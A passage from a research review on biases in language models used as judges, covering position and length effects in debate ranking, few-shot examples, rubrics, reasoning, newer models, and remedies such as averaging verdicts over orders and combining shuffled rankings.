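The title claims may explain this. Once a model has listed the links, it can identify the arguments with no replies and put them in the middle of the ranking. To place the title claim, it has to combine the strengths of several replies, but the prompts don't include QuAD's formula. In the sobriety debate, the title claim's score is less than 0.01 below the scores of the four unanswered arguments. Recalculating the first quartile without the title claims would test this explanation.

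A smaller spread is also not always an improvement. Zero-shot chain-of-thought halved the length spread, but its average across the four length groups was 0.26, the same as the plain prompt's. It did better than the plain prompt on the third quartile and worse on the shortest and longest arguments. One-shot chain-of-thought doubled the average to 0.51 but produced the largest length spread.

Each quartile contains so few arguments that most of the differences between these spreads are too small to interpret. Chance affects high correlations less than low ones, but even with the best prompt, few-shot chain-of-thought, a judge that was equally accurate in every quartile could get a spread of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 by chance if the researchers pooled the arguments. Chance could therefore explain that prompt's length spread of 0.06, but its position spread of 0.31 is clearly larger. This makes the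 evidence for uneven accuracy by position somewhat stronger with the best prompt than with the plain one.

The reordering experiment also suggests that this prompt doesn't make a model independent of order, because even with the prompt, Llama 3 70B ranked the reordered debates less accurately.

### Does listing the links explain the gain?

Sanayei and colleagues suggest that models rank arguments better when they recover the structure of the debate better. On DebatePedia, the average F1 for the links was 0.31 with zero-shot chain-of-thought, 0.54 with one worked example and 0.71 with three. The average rho for the rankings was 0.32, 0.31 and 0.46, so the rankings improved only with three examples, although one example had already improved the links considerably.

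The results for individual models make the connection look weaker still. This table compares the chain-of-thought prompts with one and three examples.

| Model | Links (F1), one example | Links (F1), three | Ranking (rho), one example | Ranking (rho), three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Command R+ | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
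| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Command R+ accounts for nearly all of the rise in average F1. Its ranking improved by 0.13, about as much as the rankings of Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, whose links hardly changed. GPT-4o's ranking improved the most, although its links got no better. The extra examples must have helped in some way other than by improving the links, perhaps by showing how to turn a list of links into a ranking.

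Command R+ also had its best ranking (0.47) with zero-shot chain-of-thought, even though the F1 for its links was only 0.09. One possible reason for the gap is that F1 counts a link only if its type and both ends are correct, so a model that wrote every link backwards would get zero even if it had understood the debate.

Better links may still improve the rankings somewhat. Giving the models the annotators' links and asking only for the ranking would show how much accuracy they lose by misreading the structure. If their rankings stayed mediocre, the main difficulty would be weighing the replies.

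### What examples can teach by accident

The correct rankings in the examples show a model more than how to judge arguments. The last argument in a debate always scores 0.5 under QuAD, so a model could learn from three examples to rank the last argument somewhere in the middle, and do the same for a new debate without reading it. Examples could also show how the researchers ordered tied arguments, which a model could not know without them.

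These habits would count as accuracy in this study, although they would be biases anywhere else. A simple control would rank arguments only by position, using how arguments in each position tended to rank in the three examples. If that ranking matched the reference almost as well as the rankings from the few-shot prompt did, the models would have learned little about judging from the examples.

In another judging task, the examples in the prompt clearly introduced a bias. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The prompt contained four examples, each with the verdict "yes" or "no". The researchers changed the examples but kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators.

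| Examples with the verdict "yes" | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. On NExT-QA it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Three "no" examples did not cause a similar shift towards rejection. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so the "no" examples first had to cancel that lean.

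Only one set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example provide some further support for the direction of the effect. Measured accuracy was 5 points higher on one dataset and 7 points higher on the other when that example's verdict was "yes".

The choice of example also matters apart from its label. Across five single examples, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%. The model that wrote the answers saw the example too, so not all of that range came from the judge. Still, the range is a reason for caution about the debate study's one-shot results, which relied on one fixed choice of examples. The large length spread with one-shot chain-of-thought might shrink or move with a different example debate.

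In a balanced set of example debates, strong and weak arguments would each need to appear both early and late, and each include both short and long ones. Three debates can't provide much of that balance. Drawing several sets of examples at random and averaging the results would show how much any one set matters.

### Telling the judge to ignore order

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge not to let order influence its verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this, along with having the judge reason before giving its verdict.

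In a direct test, the sentence had almost no effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied judges that read one text and pick a score from a rubric that describes each score. The scores normally run from 1 to 5, but the researchers listed them in ten different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would then pick each position 20% of the time.

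They fitted a model in which the choice depends on the text's quality, the judge's leniency and the option's place in the list. The standard deviation of the place effects measures how strong the position preference is. It is on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.377 means that an option in a place one standard deviation better than average has its odds multiplied by e^0.377, or 1.46. These are the averages over 12 combinations of judge and dataset:

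| Change to the prompt | Strength of position preference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 1.46 |
| Describe the scores in prose instead of a list | 0.455 | 1.58 |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | 0.373 | 1.45 |
| Let the judge score again after seeing its first score | 0.356 | 1.43 |
| Add a step-by-step check | 0.347 | 1.41 |
| Add a worked reference point at each end of the scale | 0.249 | 1.28 |

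Only the reference points reduced the preference much, and they removed just a third of it. With every version of the prompt, the preference stayed statistically significant in at least 11 of the 12 combinations. The step-by-step check had a small effect, but the standard prompt already asked for written feedback before the score, so this comparison measures the effect of extra reasoning rather than of reasoning versus none.

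An instruction may fail to reduce position bias because a single prompt shows the options in only one order. The model therefore has no information about how its verdict would change in another order, and little to correct. The same instruction could work better or worse when the options are arguments in a debate rather than rubric scores.

The closest evidence on ranking whole texts comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers at once. The prompt told it to ignore the answers' order, their length and the names of the assistants. GPT-4o still tended to favour earlier answers, though only weakly. When it wrote the ranking directly, the correlation between an answer's position and how favourably GPT-4o treated it was 0.056 to 0.118 across three datasets. The paper did not test the prompt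 without this instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction weakened the correlation.

Changing the candidates' names is no substitute either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tried it to separate a preference for certain positions from a preference for certain names, and found that Claude-v1 had both. The name it preferred was "Assistant A".

### Telling the judge where to look

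A prompt can also point the model to the important part of the text. Menschikov and colleagues tried this in their multilingual question-answering tests by adding relevance scores to the passages and telling the model to use those with high scores. They compared three versions. In the first, the relevant passage had a score of 1 and the others had 0. In the second, every passage had a score of 0, and the third had no scores.

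| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without scores | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy with correct scores | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with all scores at 0 | 72.5% | 54.9% |
| Gap between best and worst place, without scores | 1.8 points | 6.0 points |
| Gap between best and worst place, with correct scores | 3.1 points | 5.2 points |

Correct guidance didn't raise average accuracy for either model. It narrowed the gap between positions slightly for Llama and widened it for Qwen. These results are averages over all five languages, with the gap calculated within each language first.

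Menschikov and colleagues conclude that such guidance consistently lowers accuracy, but the results vary by language. Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 49% in Hindi and rose by about three points in Russian and Vietnamese. The prompt also told the models to reply that they had no answer if no score was high enough, which explains much of the sharp drop in accuracy when all the scores were 0. Refusals may also have lowered accuracy when the scores were correct.

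Pointing a model to a particular passage has limited use when the model is a judge. Someone who knows which passage answers a question can point to it, but a judge of a debate has to weigh every argument. Focus Sentence Prompting avoids this problem by repeating each sentence in turn for the judge to check.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Written reasoning can make a judge more accurate but also more sensitive to the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders and comparing the probabilities it assigned to a verdict for the same answer. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two probabilities. The mean squared error averages the squares of the differences, so it gives more weight to large ones.

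When GPT-4o chose the better answer on RewardBench, its mean absolute error was almost the same with reasoning (0.086) as without (0.087), but its mean squared error was higher with reasoning (0.083) than without (0.037). On MT-Bench, reasoning lowered the absolute error from 0.132 to 0.108 but raised the squared error from 0.056 to 0.100.

For example, suppose one judge gives an answer a 55% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, on every pair. The difference is always 0.1, so the absolute error is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.01. Another judge is always certain, but its verdict reverses completely on one pair in ten when the order is swapped. Averaged over all pairs, its absolute and squared errors are both 0.1. GPT-4o with reasoning looks like the second judge. Its two errors on RewardBench are nearly equal, so almost all of its order effect came from complete reversals.

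Wang and colleagues find that once GPT-4o had written an explanation, it put almost all its probability on the verdict the explanation supported. If reordering the texts led to a different explanation, the verdict changed too. Without reasoning, the model was more likely to split its probability between verdicts in close cases.

Prompting judges to reason had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6% on RewardBench but rose from 85.9% to 87.3% on MT-Bench. Smaller judges gained much more when they had to name a winner, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 68.6% to 74.2% on RewardBench. These tests used short answers, brief explanations and only one reasoning prompt per task.

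In the tests with six or seven answers, comparing every pair of answers before writing a ranking reduced GPT-4o's position preference. On MT-Bench, the correlation with position was 0.041 with this step and 0.056 without it. But accuracy fell from 86.8% to 83.7%, and it also fell on the other two datasets. In the debate study, reasoning with examples raised accuracy but left the position spread nearly as wide. However, Wang and colleagues measured whether GPT-4o favoured early answers, while the debate quartiles show only where the rankings were accurate.

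### A comparison of nine strategies

The most extensive comparison of remedies is Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with a study of position bias by Shi and colleagues. It tested nine strategies on five judges. The strategies included a plain prompt, a five-part rubric, chain-of-thought, an order swap, and the last three combined. Both strategies with a swap recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts.

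Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%, but no other judge gained more than two points. The combined strategy worked best overall and gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest score in the study, 71.0%. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The order swap lowered every judge's accuracy there, by up to 11 points. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so every recorded tie counted as a mistake.

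Soumik tested five current judges on pairs of identical answers, with ties allowed, and calls position bias negligible in current judges because none of the five had a preference above 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. This test can miss position bias, because a judge that recognises two identical texts will call a tie however strongly order affects it when the texts differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which used real pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini showed a marked tendency to choose the first.

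Soumik's own verdict counts show that order still mattered. On about 400 MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o declared 14 ties with the plain prompt and 83 when it judged each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54. Most of the additional ties must be pairs that received different verdicts in the two orders, which suggests that order changed at least a tenth of Gemini's verdicts and a sixth of GPT-4o's.

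The same counts cast doubt on the claim that a stronger prompt makes verdicts more consistent. Soumik bases the claim mainly on Claude, whose ties fell from 131 with the swap alone to 50 with the combined strategy. But GPT-4o had 83 ties with each, and the other three judges had more ties with the combined strategy. Even Claude's drop may have occurred because reasoning made it much more likely to name a winner, since without any swap it declared 98 ties with the plain prompt and 14 with chain-of-thought.

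The length comparison used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a longer version meant to add detail but no new facts. The table shows the share of verdicts favoring the longer text minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
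| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Reasoning and the combined strategy each moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer. With 50 pairs, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for the longer answer. The shift may be because a judge that has to write an analysis writes more praise for a more detailed answer.

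It is less certain that this preference is an error. Soumik treated a tie as the right verdict for every pair but had no human verdicts on them, and readers may also like a fuller explanation. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so length and added detail didn't always go together. Still, the result is a reason not to generalize too far from the debate study. Few-shot chain-of-thought made accuracy more even across arguments of different lengths there, but a judge could be equally accurate at every length and still prefer long arguments to short ones.

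### Rubrics

A rubric gives the judge another list to read in order, and a score's position in that list can affect how often the judge picks it. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B picked the last score on the list for 31.4% of news summaries and the first for 11.5%, although each should have been near 20%. GPT-OSS-20B instead picked the first score more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%). GPT-OSS-120B came close to an even split.

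The order of the criteria also matters. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest change was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. Order effects can affect comparisons between texts even when every text gets the same rubric. Depending on the judge and dataset, using one fixed order for the score options instead of averaging over ten orders changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because several answers often get the same whole-number score.

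Rubrics alone also did little for accuracy in Soumik's comparison. Agreement with people on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and on LLMBar the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 66.5% to 58.5%. Rubrics helped more in Chen and colleagues' tests on long research reports, which have more aspects for a judge to overlook. A rubric with several criteria could help a judge of debates in the same way, but the order of the criteria would need testing along with the order of the speeches.

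## Do larger models and reasoning models still show these biases?

Larger and newer models are usually less sensitive to position when a question has one correct answer, and reasoning before answering often makes their accuracy more even across positions. The results are much less encouraging for long texts, where reasoning has sometimes made verdicts depend more on order.

### Questions with one correct answer

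The most favourable evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested eight models ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy as the correct option moved from A to D, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English.

| Model | Plain prompt | Five examples | "Let's think step by step" | Five examples with reasoning |
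|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the average gap from 8.0 points to 3.5. The two models that did not improve, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, already had small gaps. Giving models examples without reasoning was riskier. With such examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B.

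In Li and colleagues' results, the smallest model had the largest gaps, but size predicts little among the others, even though the paper concludes that increasing a model's size significantly reduces position bias. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. With this many questions, differences of several points are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 had its largest gap, 8.1 points, when the examples included reasoning, although the paper calls the influence of examples on the largest models marginal.

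The gaps were wider outside English. With the step-by-step prompt, they averaged 9.8 points across Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in every language, but GPT-5.2's averaged 9.2 outside English, the same as Qwen3-8B's.

When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, the average gap was only 3.1 points in English and between 4.0 and 4.6 in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Some of this is probably noise, because each language had only 500 questions. If a model were right 70% of the time at all five tested positions and its errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 5 points. The gap from chance is smaller here because the same questions appeared at every position, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence of bias.

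Li and colleagues also tested the two DeepSeek models as reasoning models by switching on their thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions on both tasks. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even on multiple choice, and its accuracy there fell, perhaps because it overthought simple questions. The paper describes thinking models as almost immune to position bias, which is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

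The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on, to find out why thinking helped with the documents. In about two-thirds of them, the non-thinking version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or missed the most relevant one. A model that finds the relevant document wherever it is would be more accurate and less sensitive to position.

### Reasoning about long outputs

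Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B as a judge of long outputs with its thinking mode on and off. With the plain prompt, the model's inconsistency rate rose with thinking on, from 16.0% to 21.3% on creative writing and from 21.1% to 37.8% on medical reviews. The increase on creative writing could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger increase on medical reviews, although that result comes from only 90 pairs.

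Accuracy on creative writing nevertheless rose from 61.6% to 63.9%. If the judge never declared a tie, the published rates imply these counts:

| Verdicts on 263 creative-writing pairs | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 141 | 140 |
| Wrong in both orders | 80 | 67 |
| Changed with the order | 42 | 56 |

With thinking, the judge got fewer pairs wrong in both orders and more right in only one order, but no more right in both. Accuracy rose because a pair that is right in one order counts as half right, so the higher inconsistency rate did no obvious damage on this dataset. On the medical reviews, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.4%.

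Averaged over all the datasets and prompts, thinking lowered the judge's accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. The largest losses came when the judge ranked four surveys on the same topic. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 45% when ranking them on structure and from 65% to 48% on content. This task had the longest inputs and the most candidates to compare. Thinking helped with one set of research reports, where accuracy rose from 38% to 46%.

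### Reasoning and size in debate ranking

Sanayei and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, on their debates. Despite having 685 billion parameters, it did worse than all four general-purpose models on DebatePedia. On *Twelve Angry Men*, it did about as well as they did.

R1's weak result came partly from format errors, as it often failed to return its ranking in the required form. Worked examples with reasoning reduced these errors, but a sizeable gap remained. Scoring only correctly formatted rankings would show how much of the gap came from judgement.

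The reference ranking ignores content, so it may also have put R1 at a disadvantage if R1 weighed the evidence for each argument. But that wouldn't explain why R1 did relatively better on the play.

Model size helped more clearly. Llama 3.1 405B ranked the arguments better than Llama 3 70B, which did better than Llama 3 8B, and the improvement was especially large with the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The 8B model had trouble with longer debates and often failed to follow the required format. The largest model is also from a later release, so size may not be the only cause.

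These comparisons measure accuracy over whole debates. The published quartile scores are averages over the four general-purpose models, so they don't show whether R1 or the largest Llama performed more consistently across positions and lengths.

### When the task is in the middle

Some reasoning models also fail on simple problems placed in the middle of a long prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school maths problems, each placed at the end or in the middle of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text. The other text was similar problems with solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. There were 50 problems per condition.

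Some older models failed severely when the context contained solved problems. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems when they came at the end and 8% when they were in the middle. Between the same two positions, the scores of three of the four newer models changed by no more than four points, while the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%.

All four newer models did worse in the middle when the surrounding problems had no solutions. The table shows the percentage they solved.

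| Model | 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Middle and end | 64,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking | 100 | 68 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, thinking | 100 | 44 | 100 | 84 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6, thinking | 98 | 78 | 98 | 98 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1, no thinking | 100 | 64 | 96 | 100 | 50 |

Adding a copy of the problem at the end brought accuracy back to within four points of what it was with the problem only at the end. Repeating it in the middle helped less, raising MiMo-V2.5-Pro from 44% to 68% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 68% to 72%.

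The models could solve these problems, so many of their wrong answers may have been answers to a different problem in the text. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle condition matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% in the end condition. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, three of those five models stayed within two points of their end accuracy, even at 64,000 tokens. Position therefore reduced accuracy most when the surrounding text contained other problems that the models could answer instead.

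Thinking did not prevent these failures, but the study can't show whether it reduced them, because no model was tested both with and without thinking. The samples are also small, and Zhang and colleagues give a margin of error of about 14 points for an accuracy near 50%.

DeepSeek-V4 had small position gaps in Li and colleagues' document task, where the question always came after the documents and only the evidence moved. Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself, which was a target problem surrounded by similar problems. Judging a debate is more like the document task because the judge's instructions normally stay in one place. But each argument is surrounded by others of the same kind, as the target problem was.

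### Finding an item and weighing many

Much of the apparent conflict arises because some tasks require finding one correct item, while others require weighing many parts. Once a model has found the document with the answer, it can mostly ignore the other 19. To rank a debate, it has to compare every argument with the others, and their order can affect which comparisons it makes and how much weight it gives them.

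GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points when it looked for an answer among 20 English documents, yet about half of its verdicts on pairs of long outputs were inconsistent. Part of this contrast comes from the measures, because answers that change in opposite directions cancel out in average accuracy. This effect is limited, because a model that is right 90% of the time in each of two positions can switch between right and wrong on at most 20% of the questions.

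*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) supports the idea that position affects reasoning mainly when the model has trouble finding the relevant text. When models failed to retrieve the right information, accuracy was much lower if that information was in the middle of the input. Position barely affected accuracy for some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, when retrieval succeeded. However, models may retrieve the right text more often on easier questions, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much finding the text helps.

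When there is no agreed right answer, extra reasoning has had mixed effects. In the appeal cases of Suttle and Lillis, 58% of GPT-5 nano's verdicts changed with the order, and a higher reasoning setting reduced this to 31%. The share rose from 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, but these differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-5 nano's verdicts also became more repeatable when it was given no arguments, so some of its improvement came from less randomness.

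In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between options that had no correct answer. Chain-of-thought raised the estimated position bias of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.17 to 2.63), and reversed the bias of the fourth, Qwen 3 8B (from 0.31 to −1.14). Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, which can make an existing preference look larger on this scale.

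A judge's consistency can depend as much on the question it answers as on the model. In one experiment in *mimeo* (2026), which tested AI skills built from the public work of experts, grok-4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 93% of pairs when judging alignment but 60% when judging quality. In another experiment, the rates were 72% and 70%. Ties also affect these rates, so the 33-point difference is suggestive but not a clean measure of position bias.

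The distinction between finding and weighing doesn't explain all the results. Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 64% to 59% even on VerifyBench, where an answer is either correct or incorrect. The buried maths problems also had one correct answer each. Having a clear answer helps only if the model identifies the right question and uses the relevant evidence.

Longer reasoning also did not reliably reduce other biases in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), which compared reasoning models with closely related models on decision biases known from psychology, such as framing. The reasoning models were no less biased than the others. The tests did not cover position bias in judging.

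### The newest models

On short answers, position bias has almost disappeared from several recent judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two smaller 2026 models. They measured the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for every 2026 model, compared with more than 20 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

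The same study found that newer models can have the opposite length bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five 2026 models penalized them and often rejected a better answer after the researchers had padded it. An earlier comparison of fifteen judges, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found a strong preference for longer answers among cheap models and none among the most capable ones. A test that looks only for a preference for longer text would miss the bias against padding.

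Small models still tend to have the strongest position preferences. In *PRIMEAPE*, the average preference for the first response was +0.14, but Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48 and Llama 3.1 8B +0.30. Recent models can also be biased. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second summary.

Order still affects the most capable models when the comparison is harder. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw. The designs were typically about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of the text. Models compared 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to choose the sounder design each time.

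Anthropic's Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. Opus 4.6 did so on only 43%, although about 66% of its individual verdicts were correct. This 23-point gap is half the share of pairs it got right in only one order, so order or random variation decided about 46% of its pairs. When models were right in only one order, the sound design was often the one shown first.

When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, another model found that its explanation had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so these correct answers were not usually lucky guesses. The models often identified a flaw but wrongly discounted it as standard practice or gave too much weight to another feature of the design.

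On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model with an adjustable reasoning setting chose correctly in both orders more often when it reasoned for longer, although the gains shrank at the higher settings. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best. This is good evidence that reasoning can make comparisons more reliable, but order still affected the models. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several wrote longer chains of reasoning if the sound design came second.

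The benchmark probably overstates how often order matters in ordinary comparisons. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, so the remaining pairs were harder and more likely to produce unstable verdicts. Most models also judged each order only once, so some of the changes in the results are random.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how accurately the newest models rank the arguments of a long ordered text by position or length, or whether they favour the last speaker in a full debate. The closest evidence comes from tests on pairs of short answers, tests on pairs of experiment designs, and somewhat older models judging long reports.

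## What can be done besides changing the prompt?

A user can run the judge on the text in several orders and combine the verdicts, correct the verdicts statistically, or retrain the model. Averaging over orders is the best tested of these methods, but it only works where the order carries no meaning, so it can't correct for position bias in judging the speeches of a debate.

### Averaging over orders

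The judge can compare two texts twice, once in each order. If it gives scores, the user can average each text's two scores. If it only names a winner, the user usually calls a tie when the winner changes with the order.

Averaging each text's scores over both reading orders cancels a position advantage that is the same for every text, but may not cancel one that varies between texts. Suppose text A deserves a 7 and has no flaws, while text B deserves a 6 but would deserve a 9 without its flaws. If a judge adds two points to whichever text it reads first, A averages 8 and B averages 7, so A still ranks higher. If a judge instead overlooks flaws in whichever text it reads first, A averages 7 and B averages 7.5, so B wrongly ranks higher.

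| | A: read first, read second | B: read first, read second | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that adds two points | 9, 7 | 8, 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge that overlooks flaws | 7, 7 | 9, 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

Averaging the two orders restores A's one-point lead when the bonus for coming first is fixed. In the case of the overlooked flaws, B wins by half a point, because coming first adds three points to B's score and nothing to A's. A's averaged lead is its true lead plus half the difference between A's bonus and B's, or 1 + (0 − 3)/2 = −0.5.

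Both judges prefer whichever text comes first, so the tie rule gives a tie for each. This prevents a wrong verdict in one case, but in the other it discards a right verdict that could have been recovered.

Real order effects can depend on content too. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), order changed verdicts when only one answer displayed citations, but judges always judged two identical plain answers a tie. The paper concludes that the citations caused the order effect. But as with Soumik's identical pairs, these ties don't rule out a more general position bias. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), for example, DeepSeek judged identical texts a tie 95.8% of the time but tended to favor the second position when the texts differed.

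Calculating that lean takes two verdicts on the same pair of texts, one in each order. Verdicts run from +2 (the first text is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for one text over the other and b is its preference for whichever text comes first, the verdict is q + b when the q text comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. For DeepSeek, b averaged −0.33, a third of the step between a tie and "slightly better".

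The limits of the scale can distort this calculation. If q is 2 and b is 1, the verdicts should be 3 and −1, but the judge can't go above 2, so the calculation gives 1.5 for q and 0.5 for b.

Whether the tie rule helps depends on the task. In Soumik's tests, it raised all five judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points but lowered accuracy on LLMBar, where every pair has a clear winner. The rule can also leave most pairs without a winner. Under it, GPT-4o-mini would have named a winner in only 56 of 263 pairs of creative texts from Chen and colleagues.

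Averaging the probabilities from both orders keeps more information than the tie rule. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65% and A wins, while the tie rule would record a tie. Lukassen and colleagues recommend averaging for typed decision models, which are judges that return a verdict without an explanation, because every one they tested had a position bias.

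No rule for combining verdicts from different orders removes a preference for length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a vote over both orders identified 61% of the best answers, the same as without the vote, because the judges still favoured elaborate answers. Adjusting for length raised this to 85%, in a test where length was unrelated to quality.

### Ranking more than two items

For longer lists, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, shuffled the items 20 times, had the model rank each version, and calculated a central ranking, the one that disagrees with the 20 rankings on the fewest pairs in total. For example, the central ranking of ABC, BAC and ACB is ABC, because two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and all three put A above C.

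Shuffling the list several times and combining the model's rankings can improve accuracy. When models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, this method raised Kendall's tau from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. It also improved 13 of 16 results when models ranked passages by relevance. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the improvement that 20 gave. These models are old, and neither task involves judging long texts.

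The method comes with a proof that the central ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that every ranking gets some items in the right order and that the remaining errors are random. If the model puts long items too high in every shuffle, that error remains in the central ranking.

The table shows how many prompts each approach needs, with the total number of texts the judge has to read in brackets.

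| Items | Every pair, both orders | Five shuffles | Twenty shuffles | Every possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (4) | – | – | 2 (4) |
| 10 | 90 (180) | 5 (50) | 20 (200) | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 380 (760) | 5 (100) | 20 (400) | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

For 20 reports of 10,000 tokens each, comparing every pair in both orders takes 7.6 million input tokens. Judging all 20 reports together in 20 shuffled orders takes 4 million, but each prompt then holds 200,000 tokens, which may be more than the judge can handle well. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that position bias grew as judges compared more answers at once, which is another reason to use pairs or small groups.

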